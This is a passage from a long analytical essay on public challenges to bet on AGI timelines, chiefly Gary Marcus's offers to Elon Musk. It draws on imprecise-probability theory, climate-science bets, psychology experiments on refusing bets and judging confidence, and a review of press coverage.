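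The economist Truman Bewley gave this caution a formal basis. His *Knightian Decision Theory* drops the usual assumption that people can rank any two options and adds an assumption of inertia, that people keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. Under the rule in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences* (Bewley 2011), a person makes a change only if it raises the expected payoff under every probability distribution in that person's set. James Dow and Sergio Werlang used a different theory to find a similar gap for investors, in a 1988 working paper that became *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang 1992). The working paper shows that an investor who dislikes uncertainty has a range of prices at which they neither buy an uncertain asset nor sell it short, where standard theory allows exactly one such price. The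 range widens as the investor's dislike of uncertainty grows.

It can be reasonable to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair with a coin that might be biased either way. A person with a single probability would probably put heads at 50% for both, although they know much more about the first coin. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a man in the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to justify a precise probability that toothpaste comes next. People estimating AGI dates have more evidence than this, because they can study trends, but they have no earlier arrival of AGI to learn from.

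Elga still thinks probabilities should be precise. Suppose a person is offered two bets on the coin of unknown bias. One wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee a profit of $5, yet a person whose range runs from 0% to 100% might refuse each of them. Some philosophers reply that a good rule for imprecise probabilities would forbid refusing both, and others that refusing both is permissible. The objection has little force against people who turn down AGI bets, because challengers don't offer generous terms on both sides. Marcus offered Musk only one side, at apparently even odds, so ignoring the offer didn't mean giving up a sure profit.

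A wide probability range is a better excuse for refusing a bet when the speaker has admitted uncertainty, for example by saying that AGI could easily come by 2030 but that nobody really knows. It doesn't fit Musk's flat statement in August 2026 that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. If his range for that were 20% to 60%, he would not be lying, but he would have greatly overstated what he knew. Caplan's charge that people who refuse all bets privately know they are ignorant would then be about half right. They may well know it, but that makes them frauds only if they claimed to know more.

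Even a person with a wide range should accept some bets. The forecaster with a range of 20% to 60% should be willing to risk $100 to win $1,000 on AGI by 2030, since the break-even probability is 9%. Anyone whose range stays above 0% should accept a bet at good enough odds, so discussing the odds can reveal more than discussing whether to bet at all.

### What a counter-offer adds

The odds a person accepts set a lower limit on their probability, and the odds they refuse suggest an upper one, but silence sets neither. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates the link between odds and belief with an urn of 30 red marbles and 70 yellow ones. A reasonable bettor should pay any price up to 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the next marble is yellow.

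But observers can easily read these limits backwards, as a dispute over climate bets shows. In November 2004 the magazine Reason reported that Richard Lindzen, an MIT climatologist who doubted that warming would be severe, was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. James Annan, a British climate scientist working in Japan, wrote to him to arrange the bet. Lindzen objected that the report had taken him out of context. In Reason's *Betting on Climate Change*, the magazine's reporter accepts that he must have misheard. According to the article, Lindzen thought the odds were "about 50-50" and would be tempted to bet only if someone gave warming a much higher chance than that.

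By Annan's account, Lindzen then wanted odds of 50 to 1. On a $10,000 bet, as Grist explains, Annan would pay the full sum if temperatures fell and receive only $200 if they rose. Lindzen's break-even probability of cooling was therefore 200 / 10,200, or about 2%. His offer to bet at those odds shows that he thought cooling was at least 2% likely, not that he thought it was only 2% likely, as E&E News inferred. Someone who put the chance at 50% would find the same odds even more attractive. The evidence against Lindzen is Annan's statement that he would accept nothing less generous, but it is hard to tell from outside whether 50 to 1 was his limit or his opening bid.

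Annan (2005), in *Betting on climate change*, makes the better argument that someone who accepted the mainstream forecast could have made the same demand. He used the UN climate panel's figures to make a rough estimate of a 10% chance of cooling, about half of it from a possible large volcanic eruption. At 10%, Lindzen's side of the bet would have been worth $820 on average.

Lindzen's alternative offer has the same weakness. He would win $10,000 if the world warmed by less than 0.2°C over the 20 years, and Annan would win $5,000 if it warmed by more than 0.4°C. Annan's rough forecast, leaving volcanoes aside, was 0.3°C of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.18°C. That gives each man about a 29% chance of winning, so Lindzen could expect to gain roughly $1,400 even if Annan's forecast was right.

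A counter-offer is good evidence of belief only if someone without that belief would be unwilling to make it. Lindzen could have met that standard by offering to bet $10,000 at even money on cooling, since anyone who accepted Annan's 10% chance of cooling would expect to lose $8,000 on that bet. Annan proposed a different bet, in which the loser would pay according to how many hundredths of a degree the temperature was from an agreed figure. Lindzen doubted that anyone could measure the world's temperature so finely, and the talks ended. Scott Alexander's ten-year counter-offer to Freddie deBoer was more informative than silence, but ordinary growth might have won it for him, so someone with no strong belief in AGI might have offered it too.

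### When refusals add up

Annan approached other climate sceptics, and in June 2005 he listed seven more who had refused, including Piers Corbyn and a Russian solar physicist, Galina Mashnich. Within months Mashnich and her colleague Vladimir Bashkirtsev had accepted a $10,000 bet, as Rampton reported. E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* says the bet compared average surface temperatures in 1998 to 2003 with those in 2012 to 2017. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude in June that Mashnich was insincere. Corbyn's refusal is harder to excuse because he had bet on the weather himself, so he did not object to betting as such, though he may have disliked Annan's terms.

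Defenders of betting can fairly reply that a pattern of refusals is stronger evidence than one. In the earlier example, where the terms are agreed, a single refusal lowers the observer's figure from 70% to 44%. Three refusals for unrelated reasons would lower it to 8%. But if every sincere speaker who refuses does so because they never bet, and every insincere speaker who refuses would also turn down any bet, the second and third refusals add nothing and the figure stays at 44%.

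To learn more from a refusal, the challenger has to make new offers that remove the speaker's other reasons for refusing. The challenger can offer better odds, or a shorter bet that ties up money for less time. A neutral judge and looser wording can address doubts about the terms, and a donation to charity can replace a payment between strangers. If someone who bets on other things says AGI will probably arrive by a certain date, but turns down all these offers and proposes no alternative, they are probably less confident than they claimed. If they also refuse to risk $1,000 to win $10,000 from an opponent who can clearly pay, they are acting as if the chance of AGI by that date were below about 9%.

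How much a refusal reveals also depends on custom. On a forum where people routinely bet on their forecasts, few sincere members refuse every offer, so a refusal stands out. Defenders of bet challenges would like the same custom to apply everywhere, which would make refusals more informative. Cowen objects that science, business and journalism have long succeeded without personal bets. Robin Hanson replies in *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, on Overcoming Bias, that most of our institutions tolerate a lot of hypocrisy. Hanson may be right, but an observer still has to judge a refusal by the customs of the person who refused.

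Marcus's four offers to Musk varied little in odds or in how he made them. An observer might start out 70% sure that Musk believes his own prediction, and expect him to ignore any one challenge with 95% probability if he does and 99% if he doesn't. Four unanswered challenges would then lower the 70% to 66% if Musk had a separate reason for ignoring each one, and only to 69% if he ignored them all out of habit. Marcus could learn more by staking $1 million against Musk's $100,000 and letting Musk help choose the tasks and the judge. A refusal of that offer would be hard to reconcile with Musk's unqualified prediction for the end of 2027, but if Musk ignored it like the others, Marcus still wouldn't know whether he had read it.

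## Why people make offers they expect to be refused

Marcus did not expect Musk to take the million-dollar bet he offered in April 2024. Within days, Marcus publicised a prediction market with a 93% chance of refusal and explained why he thought Musk should refuse. He was probably not mainly after Musk's money, since telling Musk the bet was a bad one would discourage him from accepting.

A challenger can be sure of winning a bet and equally sure that nobody will accept it. In July 2013 someone on Twitter asked why defenders of betting don't bet more. Bryan Caplan answered that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth" (reprinted in Econlib, 2013). But observers can't see how confident the challenger is, and an offer is weaker evidence of that confidence than a signed bet would be.

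### What a bluff costs

Alex Tabarrok defends betting on the grounds that a bet costs a bullshitter more than an honest speaker. Economists call this costly signalling. His argument applies to signed bets, but an offer costs the challenger no money unless the target accepts, so it shows confidence only to the extent that the target might accept.

Suppose a bluffer scorns Musk's prediction in public but privately gives himself only a 40% chance of winning an even $1 million bet. If Musk accepts, the bluffer expects to lose $200,000 on average. If the chance of acceptance is 7%, as the market implied, the offer itself costs him

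0.07 × (0.6 × $1,000,000 − 0.4 × $1,000,000) = $14,000.

A challenger who is 95% sure of winning expects to gain $63,000 from the same offer. The two expected values therefore differ by $77,000, but they would differ by $1.1 million if the bet were signed.

Press attention could easily be worth $14,000 to a writer with books and a newsletter to promote. On the same assumptions, the $100,000 offer of 2022 would have cost a bluffer $1,400. Marcus's Substack drew close to 10,000 views within hours, before any newspaper had mentioned the bet, which works out at about 14 cents a view.

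Publicity can make even a losing bet worthwhile. The LessWrong post *Should you announce your bets publicly?* describes an author who bet that a man with a large following would change his mind after reading the author's book. The author had no good reason to expect to win, but the bet advertised the book to the man's followers at little cost. A challenger whose target ignores the offer gets the publicity without paying anything.

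But the $14,000 is only an average. The bluffer runs a 4.2% risk of losing $1 million, which would ruin most people, so he would have to be rich, reckless or confident of getting out of the bet. Getting out would not have been hard in 2024, because Marcus's letter named no tasks and no judge, and a bluffer could have let negotiations over either one fail.

Some people don't pay even after signing a bet. Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev lost their $10,000 climate bet with James Annan, but according to RealClimate's *Don’t climate bet against the house* (2021), they had neither paid nor answered his emails. Gavin Schmidt, the climate scientist who wrote the article, concludes that bets can't separate sincere claims from insincere ones unless a third party holds the money. Without that safeguard, an offer to bet can't show whether the person making it is sincere either.

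The calculation also leaves out something that makes bluffing more expensive. Musk is likelier to accept if the challenger is wrong, because he runs an AI company and might have seen results there that outsiders haven't. Suppose he would accept 10% of the time if the bluffer is going to lose, and 2.5% of the time if the bluffer is going to win. The overall chance of acceptance is still 7% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.5%), but six of those seven points are now bets that the bluffer loses. His expected loss rises to

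0.06 × $1,000,000 − 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $50,000.

At those rates, a challenger needs to be 80% sure of winning to break even on the offer, even though the stakes are equal. An offer to a well-informed target is therefore better evidence of confidence than the first calculation suggests. Musk's record of predicting dates gives little reason to think he is that well informed about AGI. But a challenger also takes a risk by leaving an offer open, as Marcus did until at least October 2024, because the target can wait until the result is clearer and then accept.

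### What an offer does in an argument

After offering the bet, Marcus could ask why Musk hadn't answered, as well as argue that Musk was wrong. A challenger can make such an offer in one post, but a serious reply takes much more effort because the target has to negotiate tasks, dates and judges. In their Fortune commentary, Wadhwa and Marcus mentioned twice that Musk hadn't replied, although the offer was only three days old. Marcus brought up the silence again in passing in September 2026, while disputing Musk's newest prediction.

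An offer can also show what a disagreement is about. A reader of Econlib (2017) recalled a dispute between the economists Paul Krugman and Greg Mankiw over the Obama administration's recovery forecasts. Mankiw offered to bet, and Krugman did not respond. By the reader's account, once events had proved Mankiw right, Krugman explained that he had objected to Mankiw's reasoning, not his conclusion. If they had negotiated a bet, their readers might have learned that at the start.

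Marcus's 2022 offer was partly useful even without Musk's participation, because forecasters could make numerical predictions about its five tasks. But Musk never agreed that the tasks captured what he meant, so they clarified Marcus's position more than Musk's.

Offers also attract allies. The people who added to the 2022 stake made Marcus look less like a lone critic. One reader of his April 2024 letter joked that he was in for $50 million, but with "VC cash only". If acceptance is unlikely, allies risk as little by pledging money as the challenger does by making the offer, so the size of the pool is a poor guide to how confident its members are.

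### Stakes, audience and terms

A higher stake attracts more attention but usually makes agreement harder. Two people can bet $1,000 on trust, but for $10 million they would want lawyers, proof that both sides can pay, and someone to hold the money. Each ally who joins the offer must also accept the terms. The larger sum would frighten most targets, and even $10 million would hardly tempt Musk. When Damion Hankejh raised the 2024 offer tenfold, he probably helped publicize it more than he helped bring about a bet.

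An open letter makes the target respond in front of an audience. Robin Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that people who merely argue can pretend they aren't aiming at any particular listener, so they look less hostile than people who offer to bet. Someone who writes an open letter can't pretend that. Haggling in public is also awkward, as Scott Alexander found when Freddie deBoer treated his counter-offer as a retreat. Skeptical Science's *A Climate Bet Impossible to Lose* describes a taunt that did lead to a bet. A commenter on a climate sceptic's blog asked why climate sceptics never bet on their claims, and the blog's owner, Pierre Gosselin, emailed him to propose a bet. They agreed on a ten-year bet for charity.

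A challenger who sets the terms alone can choose the questions they feel surest about. If the target then asks for changes, the audience may take that for evasion. One-sided terms improve the challenger's chance of winning a bet, but they also give a sincere target a good reason to refuse it.

### Whether the practice does any good

The best argument for public offers is that they produce dated statements, including the challenger's own, that people can check. In 2022 Marcus named five things that AI would not do in 2029, and by late 2026 at least his prediction about mathematical proofs looked likely to be wrong. A critic who had simply called Musk's prediction nonsense would have been much harder to prove wrong. So an ignored offer can damage the challenger's reputation somewhat even though no money changes hands.

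Caplan thinks a long betting record proves a lot, unlike a single bet. He compares one win to a tennis match and a record to a ranking. By June 2017 he had won all 14 of his settled bets. Readers of Econlib replied that a count of wins ignores the odds, and that he might be choosing easy bets. Ignored offers are even harder to turn into a record, because the challenger usually decides which ones people remember.

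The practice also favours people with money. The LessWrong post warns of a status competition in which whoever can stake the most is taken more seriously and writes off losses as a "business expense". Marcus and Hankejh could offer $10 million, while Nathan Helm-Burger could offer Samo Burja only $1,000, a difference unrelated to forecasting skill. In his 2012 post on Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok proposed a bet that couldn't be used to show off. Under his proposal, the New York Times would stake part of Nate Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and tell him which side he had only after the election.

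Tyler Cowen suspects that enthusiasts for betting simply enjoy seeing people get their comeuppance. Caplan replies in Econlib (2013) that he has sworn not to shame anyone who loses a bet to him, because a loser "has far more honor" than people who talk idly. But public challengers tend to shame people who decline to bet, and his oath does not cover them.

A more serious problem is that an audience may mistake the offer for evidence about the disputed claim. A reader of Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* argued that willingness to bet is informative when the bettor may know something that others don't, and less so in a debate where everyone can check the facts. Marcus had already published his reasons for doubting Musk, so his offer to bet a million dollars was evidence, at most, that he believed them.

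### Armstrong's challenge to Al Gore

J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor and forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, scored a bet even though his target had declined it. On 19 June 2007 he faxed a challenge to Al Gore, the former vice president, who was campaigning on global warming. Each would put up $10,000 for charity. Armstrong would forecast no change in temperature over ten years, and Gore could choose the forecasts of any climate model. In the letter, reprinted in NewsBusters' *Al Gore Has Not Responded to Professor's Global Warming Wager, Media Mum* (2007), Armstrong said the terms were negotiable and asked for an answer within eight days, in time for a conference talk. His research assistant had already started a website to follow the bet, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *An inconvenient bet?* (2007).

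Gore responded to Armstrong's challenge, although RealClimate says he ignored it. Fox News' *Is Al Gore Willing to Put His Money Where His Mouth Is?* reported in July 2007 that Gore's representative said he was too busy for new projects. By Armstrong's account, a spokesman also said that Gore did not want to make a financial bet. Armstrong told Caplan, in Bet On It's *Armstrong Answers*, that he had someone else in mind if Gore kept refusing. But in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), Schmidt complained that Armstrong seemed uninterested in better-designed bets that Annan and others were already offering.

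Armstrong then kept score without an opponent. In *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming*, he says he represented Gore's position with warming of 3°C a century, a figure he took from the UN climate panel. Schmidt says the panel's 2007 forecasts were much closer to 2°C. The original terms, in NewsBusters' *Ivy League Professor Bets Al Gore $10,000 He’s Wrong About Global Warming*, averaged the size of the forecast errors across stations, but Armstrong's later tally used satellite data and counted the months in which each forecast was closer.

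After the ten years ended in December 2017, Armstrong claimed a moral victory, and he was right that his forecast had been closer in more months. But 3°C a century is only 0.03°C a year, so the two forecasts barely differed at first and ordinary weather decided many of the early months. Armstrong himself had put his chance of winning at somewhat under 70%, because temperatures vary so much within a decade. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* notes that the warming forecast was more accurate in the last two years. By 2020, according to RealClimate, the satellite trend since 2007 was above even the rate Armstrong had assigned to Gore. Someone who read only the Fox News headline could easily have concluded the world had stopped warming.

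Climate scientists have also worked out who would have won a bet that nobody accepted. RealClimate's contributors offered to bet against a forecast of global cooling by Noel Keenlyside and colleagues. Nobody accepted, and the contributors later reported that they would have won easily. They were right about the temperature, but temperature records would have shown that even if they had never offered the bet.

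### Signs that a challenger wants a bet

A challenger who hopes for agreement will usually negotiate the odds. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a bet between two forum users. The one who expected a crash by the end of 2026 staked $5,000 against the other's $25,000, and so needed only about a 17% chance of winning to break even. They defined a crash by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which left little to argue about. When a question needs more judgement, a serious challenger proposes a neutral judge, or a panel that both sides choose, as Marcus and Brundage did.

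Approaching the target privately first also helps. The target can then object to a task or ask for better odds without looking weak, and the challenger can still publish the terms if the talks fail. A modest stake makes agreement easier because neither side risks ruin. Marcus and Brundage promised to donate their full sums whoever wins, so the result decides only which charities receive the money. This makes their bet much easier to accept, but a weaker test of belief.

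Marcus's 2022 letter to Musk had some of these features, since he asked Musk to get in touch about the rules and started with a fairly modest stake. His 2024 letter had fewer. Marcus was probably willing to pay if he lost, but by then he was working much harder to show that Musk wouldn't bet than to find terms Musk might accept.

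## Experiments on refusing to bet and on the effect of confidence

Nobody knows how often someone in Musk's position would refuse a bet on a prediction he believed. In psychology experiments, though, many students and sports fans turned down money for reasons unrelated to what they expected to happen.

### Turning down free money

Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, offered people bets against the candidates and teams they supported. In one study they approached college basketball fans who were about to watch their team play. Each fan would get $5, or something of similar value, if the team lost, and would pay nothing if it won. 46% refused, according to *Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket* (Morewedge, 2015), a summary of a talk on the research.

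A bet with no stake has a break-even probability of zero. By the sincerity inference, the fans who refused a free bet against their team must have thought it could not lose, which is hard to believe of nearly half the fans. Morewedge and his co-authors think they refused because taking the money would have felt disloyal and made them doubt their commitment to the team.

The researchers also looked for other explanations, starting with optimism. In The New York Times' *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*, Morewedge describes a study of more than 100 University of Chicago business students in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. The payouts depended on each student's own forecast. A student who gave Al Gore a 75% chance could choose between $10 if Gore won and $30 if George W. Bush won, each worth $7.50 on average by her own figures. A student who disliked risk might have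 picked the likelier $10 for that reason alone, a problem the free $5 doesn't have.

*Most people won't bet against favorite candidates, teams*, from The Journalist's Resource, also reports no evidence that fans feared jinxing the result or objected to profiting from suffering. Fans were happy to bet on the misery of rival supporters. Describing the bet as insurance didn't persuade them to take it, but a larger payout or sending the money to charity helped. The reluctance doesn't seem to depend on fear of what others would think. *Disloyalty aversion* (Tang, Morewedge and colleagues, 2017) found in seven studies that people were more reluctant to bet on the failure of someone close to them than on their own, even in private.

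Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?*, gave people the option of not betting. They recruited 94 students at the University of Warwick who were looking forward to the 2018 football World Cup and had named England among their three favourite teams. Before each of six England matches, some of the students received £3 to keep or to bet at a bookmaker's odds. In 192 choices, the students backed England 53% of the time and the opponent 17%, although a winning £3 bet on Tunisia would have returned £27. Loyalty explains only part of this, because those who backed England also tended to say they were picking the likeliest winner.

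In another 24% of the choices, the students kept the £3. When England lost, those who had backed England became about half a point less happy on a seven-point scale, compared with those who had kept the money. When England won, they were no happier than those who had kept it. Someone who bets on an outcome they hope for risks being disappointed by both the outcome and the lost bet, so a believer who longs for AGI could decline a bet for that reason.

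Loyalty is a poor excuse for Musk. Marcus was asking him to back his own prediction, and Musk runs an AI company, so loyalty should have made the offer more attractive. Loyalty is a better excuse for someone who expects AGI soon and dreads it, because they would be profiting from something they are trying to prevent. It also applies to AI company employees when a challenger tells them to bet against AGI as insurance. That may be sound financial advice, but the employees are in much the same position as the basketball fans.

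The 46% gives a rough idea of how much loyalty could affect the inference. In the earlier example, 30% of sincere speakers backed out of an agreed bet, and a refusal lowered an observer's estimate of the chance that a speaker was sincere from 70% to 44%. If loyalty raised the 30% to 46%, the estimate would fall only to 54%.

### Betting on familiar subjects

People also prefer to bet on subjects they think they understand. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested this in five experiments, mostly with students. In the first, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on the answer and on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their stated confidence. Someone who was 75% confident, for example, could instead draw from a bag of 100 numbered chips, 75 of which would win.

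If willingness to bet depended only on belief, the students should have been indifferent between betting on their own answer and taking the alternative. Those playing for money, at $1.50 a win, chose their own answer 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or more. Among unpaid students the figures were 22% and 69%, so real money weakened the effect of confidence but didn't remove it.

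People are usually more confident about subjects they know well, so Heath and Tversky separated confidence from knowledge in another experiment. They asked 108 students to predict 12 events, such as which film would win the next Oscar for best picture, and to say whether they knew much about the subject. The table shows how often students preferred betting on their own prediction to betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning.

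| Knowledge of the subject | Own chance below 50% | Own chance 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36% | 58% |
| High | 61% | 69% |

Students who felt knowledgeable would bet on a prediction even when they thought it would probably be wrong. Heath and Tversky explain this in terms of credit and blame. A football expert gets credit for winning a bet and can call a loss an upset. Someone who knows little about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish after a wrong one.

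This preference can lead people to choose bets they are less likely to win. In a further experiment, 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football, and little about the other, ranked bets on both subjects against matched lotteries. They liked bets on their strong subject best. Those bets would have won 60% of the time and the lotteries 69%, because the students were most overconfident about the subject they knew best.

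The last experiment did not use stated probabilities. Stanford students said how much they valued a bet that would pay $15 if more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates had campus housing, and the median answer was $7.50. Other students valued the opposite bet at $10. One of the two bets must pay, so together they are worth exactly $15, but the prices add up to $17.50. For a similar pair of bets about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the prices were $3 and $7. If read as probabilities, the prices would total 117% for Stanford and 67% for Las Vegas.

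Heath and Tversky's figures support a milder conclusion than their own, which is that deriving beliefs from people's choices between bets is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible". Across all the pairs, the average price was $7.12 for familiar subjects and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, when a neutral bettor would have paid $7.50. On a $15 prize, $5.96 corresponds to a 40% chance instead of 50%. An effect of that size could easily explain why someone who is 55% sure of a claim turns down an even bet on it, but not why they turn down odds of ten to one.

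Musk presumably considers himself well informed about AI, so on this evidence a bet about AI should have appealed to him. Some of the tasks Marcus chose in 2022, such as cooking, were less obviously within Musk's expertise. Freddie deBoer's terms were even further from his target's subject. They included the Gini coefficient, which people might feel unqualified to bet on even if they know a great deal about AI.

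People also avoid bets when the odds are unclear. Moore and colleagues (2010) ran three experiments to separate this dislike of ambiguity from feeling competent, and found that each had its own effect. So a vague definition of AGI could deter even an expert from betting.

### Paying for accurate answers

Defenders of bet challenges can point to experiments in which money changed what people said. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party often describe the economy more favourably than its opponents do, even on plain matters of fact. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people believe the answers they give. They asked representative samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008 five factual questions on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and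 $2 in 2008.

Bush was president both times, so an error suited a partisan's own party if a Republican made the economy look better than it was or a Democrat made it look worse. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were errors of this kind and 28.1% were errors in the other direction, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the gap was 6.1 points. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) also used payments to study partisan answers, and Prior and colleagues describe its findings as broadly consistent with their own.

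Paying people a dollar or two an answer therefore removed about half of the apparent bias. This supports the suspicion behind bet challenges, that people make claims they would not stand behind if money were involved. The effect was strongest among those who knew most about politics, who were the most biased group when unpaid but no more biased than anyone else when paid. Public figures who make predictions about AI are usually well informed too, so their knowledge does not guarantee that they mean what they say.

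The respondents may have been careless rather than dishonest. In the 2008 survey, a third group got no money, only a request in red type to answer as accurately as they could. The gap was 9.9 points with no incentive, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the request. If asking for accuracy works as well as paying for it, an interviewer who wants to know what Musk really expects might start by asking him for a careful probability.

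The request barely changed the share of correct answers, which went from 33.2% to 33.5%. Respondents made fewer errors that suited their party and more that didn't. If they had known the truth and hidden it, more of them should have answered correctly after the request. They seem to have been guessing, and to have guessed less in their party's favour once asked to take care. This fits the Fortune commentary's milder accusation, that Musk's predictions are hunches, better than it fits an accusation of lying.

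Half of the people in the 2008 survey saw questions that mentioned President Bush by name. Naming him seemed to increase the bias and make the incentives about half as effective, although both differences could be due to chance. A bet challenge from a well-known opponent might similarly make people treat a question about dates as a question about whose side they are on.

These experiments also differ from a bet because every respondent in the paid group could earn money without agreeing to terms or risking a loss. The researchers assessed sincerity by comparing paid and unpaid answers, so they had no refusals to interpret. Their results are evidence that people exaggerate when no money is at stake, but not that the people who exaggerate are the ones who refuse to bet.

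### How an audience judges confidence

Offering to bet a million dollars is also a way of showing confidence, and confidence can be persuasive. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) report three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated, so stocks he gave a 70% chance, for example, rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two his confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought he was, a pattern psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

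Confidence can backfire when the speaker makes a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments on how students judge witnesses. *The Psychologist* describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. The students first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney and colleagues conclude that listeners care whether a speaker's confidence matches what the speaker knows.

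MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney got a similar result when they asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People apparently have to learn to consider how well the two match, since *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that five- and six-year-olds took account of each only separately.

Some listeners are wary of confidence even before they see a mistake. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is fairly certain. AGI dates are very uncertain, so a reflective reader might see less expertise in both a highly confident prediction and a million-dollar offer to bet against it.

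If these findings apply to Musk, he should have lost less credibility when his hedged 2024 prediction failed than he would if his unhedged prediction for the end of 2027 failed. Marcus took a similar risk with his 2022 list. If AI does three of the tasks on it, he should lose more credibility than a critic who had only expressed doubts.

However, the experimenters told the students about the witnesses' mistakes almost immediately. Readers who saw Marcus's first offer in 2022 have to wait until 2029 to learn who was right, and many will have forgotten the offer by then. A confident speaker can therefore have seven years of extra credibility before losing any for being wrong, and may never lose it if nobody reminds the audience.

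### From the laboratory to public challenges

None of these experiments tested the effect of offering or refusing a bet. Price and Stone varied the probabilities that advisers gave, and Tenney and colleagues varied how sure witnesses sounded. Their results therefore can't show whether Marcus's million-dollar offer made him more convincing, or whether Musk's silence made Musk less convincing. Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing readers two opposing forecasts, adding a bet offer for some of them, and varying whether the person challenged accepts, refuses, makes a counter-offer or says nothing. They could then ask readers how likely the event is and how sincere each speaker seems, since readers might doubt Musk's honesty without changing their minds about AGI.

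The experiments on refusals leave out much of what makes AGI bets unattractive. The football and election predictions in Heath and Tversky's expert study were all settled within five weeks, so the students didn't have to worry about tying up money for years or what it would be worth after AGI. Most of the other bets also let people win without risking their own money. Sincere participants therefore had fewer reasons to refuse than Musk did, and sincere people may refuse real challenges more often than the experiments suggest.

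The effect of the small stakes is harder to judge. The basketball fans accepted more often as the payout rose, so a very large sum might overcome most people's reluctance. But a million dollars is such a small share of Musk's wealth that most of the fans were probably turning down more, relative to their own wealth, than he was.

The subjects were also private individuals, and nobody challenged them by name in front of an audience. The closest evidence on the effect of an audience is a 1986 study by Curley, Yates and Abrams, which Heath and Tversky cite. People generally prefer to bet on a box whose contents they know, and in that study the preference was stronger when they expected others to see what was in the unknown box. An audience might therefore make the person challenged more reluctant to bet on anything uncertain. It might also provoke a proud person into betting, as a taunt did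 with the climate sceptic Pierre Gosselin.

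## How news coverage treated the claims and the challenges

Marcus needed press coverage for his offers to reach people who didn't read his newsletter. Any damage to Musk's credibility from his silence depended on whether reporters mentioned the challenge, got its terms right and checked both men's claims.

### June 2022

VentureBeat covered the first offer within about a day of Musk's tweet. The headline was about Musk's claim, but the bet and an interview with Marcus filled most of the article. The reporter advised taking Musk's tweets "with truckloads of salt", citing his posts about Tesla's shares and Kanye West's presidential campaign but no forecast he had got wrong. The bet got Marcus into the article, but he spent much of the interview on wider concerns that had little to do with 2029, including misinformation, money going into the wrong kinds of AI, and businesses that treat AI as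 a cure for everything.

The Next Web followed on 3 June with a headline asking why Musk was "too chicken" to bet. The writer printed all five tasks, went through Musk's promises about driverless cars, Hyperloop tunnels and brain implants, and named him the "Chicken Executive Officer". The writer also doubted that "a single serious person working in the field", investors aside, would endorse Musk's date, but quoted only Marcus. Eleven days later, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus thought Musk would probably win on Marcus's terms. Scott Alexander added that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking Musk's side. These forecasters are not the same as people working in the field, but a reporter who had asked around in June 2022 could probably have found someone to defend Musk's date.

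Fortune published the challengers' commentary on 3 June, with a note that the opinions were theirs alone. In it, Wadhwa and Marcus gave the full terms of the bet and reminded readers that Musk's promised self-driving taxis had not arrived. The website Insurance Thought Leadership republished the piece under Marcus's name as *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*, and Duke CE, a business school publisher, ran another version that urged Musk to back his claims with money.

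Marcus may well have been right when he wrote on 7 June that the press had covered the bet widely, but these five articles all drew on the same few people. VentureBeat interviewed Marcus, The Next Web interviewed and reprinted him, and he helped write the other three. A reader who saw all five could easily have mistaken them for agreement among independent journalists.

### April 2024

Business Insider interviewed Marcus about his million-dollar offer in 2024, and the Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about it, according to Marcus. Other outlets reported Musk's prediction without mentioning the bet. In Fortune, Morris (2024) wrote up Musk's interview the next morning in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, perhaps before he could have heard of the offer.

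Morris was more critical of Musk's record than VentureBeat had been. He noted that self-driving Teslas had been "right around the corner" for years, that the date for SpaceX's flight to Mars had slipped from 2024 to 2029, and that the Cybertruck was more than two years late. He wrote that Musk's forecasts tend to be premature when he has something to sell, and that Musk was then trying to raise billions for his AI company, xAI. Morris also recalled that Musk had previously expected AGI in 2029, but did not mention that two people had challenged Musk to a $500,000 bet on that forecast in Fortune itself less than two years earlier.

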